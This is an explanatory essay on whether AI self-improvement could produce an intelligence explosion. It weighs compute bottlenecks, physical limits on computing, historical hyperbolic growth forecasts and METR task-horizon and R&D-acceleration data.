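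Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from other industries come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He found the limits they imply on the speed of progress implausibly low. He thought researchers with unlimited time to think could speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, running smaller ones and optimizing every piece of code. He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

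The first two arguments are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't indicate whether it is too high or too low. The third does, but it rests on his own judgment and on conversations with AI researchers.

The ceilings are also very sensitive to α, the weight on computing power, which Davidson assumed to be one half. With ρ = −0.2, the greatest possible speed-up is 32-fold if α is one half, about 3,000-fold if it is a fifth and only 3-fold if it is four-fifths. Determining the ceiling therefore requires knowing both σ and how much an extra 1% of computing power speeds up research today.

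### Measuring the trade-off in AI companies

A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates discussed here that use data from AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that computing power and staff are strong substitutes.

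Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because informative experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. They replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

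The same history supports both answers because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the size of the leading models became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, as they would with a good substitute for staff. But if these large experiments are what matters, companies spent a growing share on something whose cost was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

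Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can explode only if new ideas become easier to find as research progresses. They consider this fairly implausible, and it would allow even a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1. Whether software alone could explode therefore depends largely on which of their two estimates of σ is right.

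The data are too weak to settle that choice. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing power was split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when research used a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never varies in their data, even though the second estimate is meant to measure that number's effect. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

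Davidson had anticipated the argument about large experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments the world could run must have fallen over the past ten years. Yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which only the number of large experiments matters. It is weaker evidence about a software-only acceleration, because total computing power was growing rapidly during those years.

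He also pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. But better algorithms also make the leading models more capable, and if experiments have to match that capability, the gain cancels out. A better way of predicting how large models behave from small ones would help. If experiments a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many. One such advance would relax the limit only once, so further relief would depend on continued advances.

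*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the intermediate case of σ = 1, where fixed computing power slows research but sets no absolute ceiling. It gives computing power two-thirds of the weight, so multiplying the number of researchers by eight only doubles the research effort. This cuts the effective returns to research to a third. The paper puts *r* slightly below 1 when researchers and computing power grow together, and at about 0.3 when only the number of researchers grows. With that weighting, software progress alone could reach infinity only if *r* were above 3. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and treat computing power as a separate problem.

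More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves the computing power for experiments out of its model. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI company Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that if models became able to improve themselves fully, available computing power would almost entirely determine the pace of progress.

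*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), to which Whitfill and Wu also contributed, presents a broader model. It measures AI capability by an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. With human labor and computing power for training held fixed, AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared. The gain has been rising, so the threshold may not be far away. But Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of labor, data or computing power could weaken the feedback later, so crossing the threshold might accelerate progress only temporarily.

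Davidson gave only a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements would raise effective training power at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips. In his preferred range for ρ, the bottleneck has little effect until AI systems supply thousands of times as much research labor as people do, so progress could accelerate a great deal before the bottleneck stopped it.

### A minimum round length set by law

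Governments could also impose a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined American legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Developers would have to wait before using a new leading model to help build more capable successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to work on safeguards.

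A compulsory wait would set a minimum generation time. With three-month training runs and no other delays, developers can complete at most four rounds a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce this to two. If AI shortened training to one week, developers could complete 52 rounds a year without the wait but fewer than four with it. The rule is therefore much more restrictive when progress is fast than when it is slow. With one-week training, Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow 17 rounds a year.

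The rule would prevent a literal singularity, but it wouldn't limit how much developers gain in each round, and they could keep using the previous model while they wait. It would also have to cover every way a model can contribute. If it applied only to much stronger models, a company could release a series of slightly stronger ones, each below the threshold. Developers in countries without the law would not have to wait.

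### How far physics allows computing to go

Even without delays, computing power has physical limits, and one of them is energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. If each operation needs to erase about a thousand bits, energy efficiency can improve by a factor of at most 240,000, or about 18 doublings, which would take 36 years at one doubling every two years.

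Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

A much higher limit follows from quantum mechanics, which restricts how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another. The maximum number of changes per second is

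2E/(πħ)

where *E* is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that turns its entire mass into energy for computing. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit comes to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a machine would be less like a laptop than a contained nuclear explosion, so practical limits will almost certainly be far lower.

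Lloyd's bound is about 119 doublings above 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. How long the climb takes depends on the pace:

| Length of each doubling | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to Lloyd's bound |
|---|---|---|
| always two years | 40 years | 237 years |
| half as long each time, apart from the fixed five weeks | 5.8 years | 15.7 years |
| half as long each time | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

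In the last row, the process would reach a physical limit long before the ceiling. By the 59th doubling, about halfway to the ceiling, a round would be shorter than the time light takes to cross a computer ten centimeters wide. A signal about an improvement on one side of the machine could not reach the other side before the next improvement was due.

Storage is also limited. Sandberg uses a result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein to calculate that a one-kilogram system with a radius of one meter can hold about 10^43 bits. He notes that such limits are so high that they rule out little except infinite storage.

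Using more matter would let growth continue, but only for a while. Turning the whole mass of the Sun into computers at Lloyd's bound would add about 101 doublings, or two centuries of growth at one doubling every two years. Using all of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars would add only 38 more doublings, or 76 years of growth, but light needs tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A quantity proportional to *t*³ has a growth rate of 3/*t*, which is 3% a year after a century of expansion and 0.3% after a millennium. Sandberg concludes that any growth that depends on physical resources must eventually slow in this way. Knowledge and culture might depend less strictly on those resources, though the number of useful facts about nature could also be finite.

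An intelligence explosion would probably stop well below these limits. Ord's paper for Forethought lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the limited information in the available training data. More computing power cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded. Different explosions might therefore end at different levels, depending on the methods the AI systems started with.

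### S-curves that begin like explosions

Growth under a ceiling traces an S-curve. In the logistic version, the growth rate falls from the very beginning, so the curve can look exponential at first but never faster than that. Other S-curves start out super-exponential. Suppose that progress follows Yudkowsky's hyperbolic law but slows down near a ceiling *K*:

dx/dt = k·x²·(1 − x/K)

The growth rate is k·x·(1 − x/K). It climbs until *x* reaches half the ceiling and only then declines.

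Let *x* start at 1 with a doubling time of two years, and let the ceiling be one million. Without the ceiling, *x* would become infinite after 2.9 years. When *x* reaches 1,000, a day before that date, the unlimited curve and the S-curve with the ceiling still differ by less than 1%. On that date, the unlimited curve goes to infinity, while the S-curve is still below a tenth of its ceiling. The S-curve reaches half its ceiling about 18 minutes later and then levels off.

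The singular equation would fit a forecaster's data up to *x* = 1,000 almost perfectly, and it would correctly predict the date of the upheaval. But the forecaster could not tell from the data how high the curve would rise, because *x* would have followed practically the same path up to 1,000 if the ceiling were one billion instead of one million.

A total can also look super-exponential when one part of it follows an ordinary logistic curve. Suppose an old technology supplies a constant 100 units, while a new one starts at 1 unit and doubles every year while it is far below its ceiling. The total goes 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132. Its annual growth rate rises from 1% to 14% in five years, although neither part is growing faster than exponentially. As the new technology takes over, the total's growth rate approaches 100% a year, then falls once the new technology nears its ceiling.

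## What the records of growth show

A fixed doubling time describes the chip industry fairly well, but it fits longer records badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six measures of how well people store, transmit and process information. The three technical measures were how much data fits into a given volume, how much a cable can carry and how many calculations a machine performs per second. The other three took account of cost. Five of the six records reach back to the nineteenth century, and they cover technologies from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The researchers kept only the points in each record that improved on all earlier ones.

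An earlier analysis of the same data had assumed exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Differentiating it gives dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), which is the power law from earlier with a growth exponent of *p* = 1 − λ. Growth is exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative. They also allowed for errors that persist over time, so that a long run of good years would not count as many separate pieces of evidence for a bend in the curve. In all six records, λ was statistically significantly below zero, so they rejected the exponential.

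This result doesn't establish a singularity, because every curve in the family with a negative λ has a doubling time that falls linearly to zero, and so reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers therefore tried two other kinds of super-exponential growth and compared all the fits with a score that penalizes each extra parameter.

| Fitted form | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? | Result |
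|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | constant | no | rejected in all six records |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | constant, then constant at a new value | no | best score in five |
| Hyperbola | falls in a straight line to zero | yes | best score in one |
| Double exponential | keeps halving at regular intervals | no | worse than the hyperbola in four |

The scores of the three super-exponential forms were too close to rank them, and the dates of the fitted singularities were too uncertain to be meaningful. But the choice of form matters for forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus had found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical calculators. If progress was slow and steady before the break and fast and steady after it, a hyperbola fitted to both periods would match the past well but predict future progress incorrectly.

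In their appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the same hyperbola without assuming that better computers speed up the design of computers, so the curve alone doesn't show that this feedback occurred. They suppose that an innovation arrives when the last of many requirements is met, and that its cost falls as the probability that it has already arrived rises. If there is a latest possible date for its arrival, the cost reaches zero on that date and performance per dollar becomes infinite.

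Several of the same researchers ran into a similar problem in a larger 2013 study, which compared Moore's Law with Wright's Law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An outside expert quoted by MIT News found it surprising that both laws fitted past data equally well. When production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same curve, so we can't tell from cost records alone whether experience or the passage of time lowered costs.

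Computing since 2011 has not clearly followed the hyperbola. The doubling time for recent AI chips does not appear to be shrinking, as the comparison with Kurzweil's formula showed.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast had an exact date, which has now passed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals in a confined space compete, so their growth slows as they become more numerous. The three researchers suggested that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead get better at supporting itself. They let the growth rate rise with a power of the population and found

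N = 1.79 × 10^11/(T − t)^0.99

where *T* is 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The growth exponent is 2.01, almost exactly that of the halving-times argument with continuous upgrading. The typical error was about 7% over nearly two thousand years.

According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite, but used the equation to draw attention to population growth. Still, the curve matched the actual population for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still above the formula's prediction. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

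| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The law failed for the growth rate some twenty years before it failed for the population itself. On the curve, growth should have risen from 1.6% a year in 1965 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. Instead it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. The population took longer to fall behind because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead of the curve.

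Von Foerster and his colleagues were reassured by how stable their predicted date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But a process that follows a hyperbola for a while and then levels off would have produced the same series of improving forecasts. Their data also spanned fewer than five doublings on the fitted curve, despite covering almost two millennia, and they were extrapolating to infinitely many more.

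The date was less certain than the formula suggested. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article with an interactive version of the model, points out that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. The article attributes the model's failure to finite resources. That explains why the curve had to fail eventually, but not why it failed in the late twentieth century, when food and space hadn't run out. As people became richer and better educated, they had fewer children. Nothing in the equation represented that choice, so checking the fit could not have revealed it.

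### Islands, farms and factories

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why a hyperbola might have fit population growth for so long. He assumed that technology determined how many people the land could feed, and that more people had more ideas, which everyone could use. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population rises in step with technology, then the growth rate of population is also proportional to population, which gives the law dN/dt = k·N². Kremer compared this law with population estimates from one million BC onwards and found that larger populations had grown faster until recent times.

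That trend could have other causes, so he also compared regions that had started with similar technology but different population sizes. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. Around 1500, the Old World supported roughly five people per square kilometer, the Americas about 0.4 and mainland Australia about 0.03, while the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out.

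This is better evidence for feedback than any curve, because it compares regions at the same date instead of extending a trend. But there are only five regions, and they differed in much besides size. For example, the Old World had more animals and plants that were easy to domesticate. Most population figures for prehistory are also little more than guesses.

Kremer's explanation also shows why the 1960 forecast failed. In his loop, people produce technology, and technology produces more people. The second link broke when higher incomes stopped leading parents to have more children. Machines that did research could restore it, since a richer society could build more of them. We can't tell from the population record how strong the restored loop would be.

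*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits world economic output over two million years with a few ordinary exponentials, each taking over from the last. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so after they began to farm, and about every 15 years under modern industry. The growth rate hardly changed within each period, then rose about a hundredfold in a comparatively short transition to the next.

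In Hanson's account, output never becomes infinite, but growth could jump again. If that jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would then double in days or weeks. Hanson thought his data only weakly suggested such a change within a century, which seems right because the pattern contains only two transitions. His curve also needs more parameters than a hyperbola, and each added parameter makes a good fit easier to achieve. However, he would expect the steady growth seen since the mid-twentieth century, which the hyperbola failed to predict. The figures for the distant past are too poor to show which curve is better.

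### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely used record of this kind for AI systems is METR's time horizon, usually given for a 50% success rate. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had reported a similar pattern, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

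The figures for 2026 fit steady doublings at the new, faster pace, although the numbers above look like a doubling time that keeps shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR replaced its tasks again in November, adding much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months (110 days). Comparing leading models over time shows when the pace changed.

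| Period | Horizon at the start | Horizon at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 3.5 minutes | 5 minutes | over 2 years |
| May 2024 to February 2025 (to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2.6 months |
| February to November 2025 (to Claude Opus 4.5) | 1 hour | 5.3 hours | 3.7 months |
| November 2025 to September 2026 (to GPT-6 Astra) | 5.3 hours | about 40 hours | 3.4 months |

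Progress accelerated sharply in 2024, and there is little sign of another large acceleration since. Choosing other models would change the first two rows, and the last row mixes two sets of tasks. Still, two exponentials with a break between them describe these data at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as was also true of Nagy's six records. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does.

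*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, plausibly links the faster trend to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Its author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large part of computing budgets. It had not slowed by the autumn. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and under 20 if the old trend continued. In March, she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this looked much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

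Her 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the January set had few tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR also found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. An error like that changes the shape of the curve at its recent end, which is the part that matters for telling an exponential from a hyperbola.

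Other checks support the trend more strongly than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

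Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, so some of that year's acceleration probably came from how the scale measures difficulty. This can't explain the fast doublings since then, because the models were already past that stretch.

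### The AI 2027 curve

In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. As titotal objected, this schedule makes the horizon infinite after 45 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected growth in the horizon to become faster than exponential at some point, because a system better than people at everything should be able to do tasks of any length that people can do. Its horizon ought to be infinite, and exponential growth would never reach that. They acknowledged, however, that METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, and that people also fail more often on longer tasks. Even a superhuman system might therefore have a finite, though very long, measured horizon.

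Their reply makes an eventual upward bend more plausible, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. An exponential trend could also reach very long horizons, but it would take longer.

The first attempt to test the curve came within months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A LessWrong user, tdko, called this strong evidence against the super-exponential model, because the line on the scenario's chart stood at four hours for the end of that year. It was good evidence against that line. But the schedule with 10% shorter doublings, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, is much lower at first and hardly differs from its exponential rival:

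| Date | 80% horizon, steady 4.5-month doublings | 80% horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| August 2025 | 32 minutes | 33 minutes |
| November 2025 | 51 minutes | 54 minutes |
| November 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2027 | 35 hours | 880 hours |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | infinite |

GPT-5 was slightly below both columns. Even now, after 20 of the 45 months, the columns differ by a factor of only about 2.2, no more than the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered plausible. A year from now the ratio would be about 25, large enough to be obvious.

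Ramez Naam thinks all of these forecasts are too high for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. One common method of estimating horizons from other test scores gives 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026 at 80% success, while the companies' own figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap had widened since June.

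Everyday research tasks are messier than test tasks, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messy ones. But Naam's comparison exaggerates the gap if some requests were impossible, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of requests were impossible regardless of length, no system could reach 80% success, and even a very capable one would have a horizon of zero. So the internal figures are good evidence that test horizons overstate what AI can do unaided at work, but they don't measure the exact ratio reliably.

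### How much of the research AI does

A time horizon measures what a system can do, but the growth equations depend on how much AI systems speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure that speedup. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it.

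Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind AI 2027, took the assessment very seriously. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the AI 2027 scenario had not reached until five months later. Their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able in 2027 to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than it would with the best human team working without AI.

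One of their calculations also used a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026. A straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola all fit that value and the 1.7 for November equally well, but they give very different results for January 2028. The straight line reaches 2.9, the exponential reaches 3.9, and the hyperbola becomes infinite.

By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, so doubling the pace does not require AI to do nearly all of the research. Research could not go any faster until AI took over some of the remaining half. A singularity therefore depends on whether AI can do the parts that people still do.

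METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers judge them. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good.

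These two results are narrow, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI already does research on its own. They are consistent with a loop in which AI does a growing share of the engineering while people supply most of the judgment. That would be enough to double the pace. Whether the loop can eventually run without people depends on how quickly models improve at judgment, and we have no long record of that to extrapolate from.

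### Differences that appear too late

Better data would be of limited help, because a curve that leads to infinity looks like one that doesn't for most of the time before the singularity. If an exponential and a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2 start at the same level with the same growth rate, the hyperbola is only 4% higher after a quarter of the time to the singularity. It is 21% higher halfway there and 1.9 times as high after three-quarters of the time. If a measurement could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, nobody could be sure which curve the data followed until about four-fifths of the time had passed. A forecaster who could adjust the exponential to fit the data would need to wait even longer.

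The growth rates of exponential and faster-than-exponential processes diverge before their levels do, as the population record shows. But estimating a growth rate takes several measurements, and estimating how it changes takes more. AI horizons double every three or four months, so a year contains only three or four doublings. By the time there are enough doublings to identify a trend, its cause may have changed, as seems to have happened with reinforcement learning in 2024.

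Even with perfect data, the shape of the curve depends on the measure. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, so the same steady progress can look either exponential or linear. A literal singularity would still be visible after taking logarithms. AI systems, for example, may gain the same number of points on an index every year while the length of the tasks they can complete doubles.

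Other changes of scale can create an infinity where there was none. Suppose that a machine fails ten times in every 100 hours of work, and that its makers eliminate two of those failures each year:

| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

If a machine's failure rate falls in a straight line to zero in year five, the time between failures follows a hyperbola with a singularity in that year. The singularity means only that the machine has become completely reliable.

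Steady, unspectacular improvement could likewise produce an infinite time horizon. Computing speed per dollar and the amount of research done in a year have no such built-in endpoint. If either followed a hyperbola, the infinity could not be an artifact of the measurement scale, and growth would have to depart from the curve before the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.
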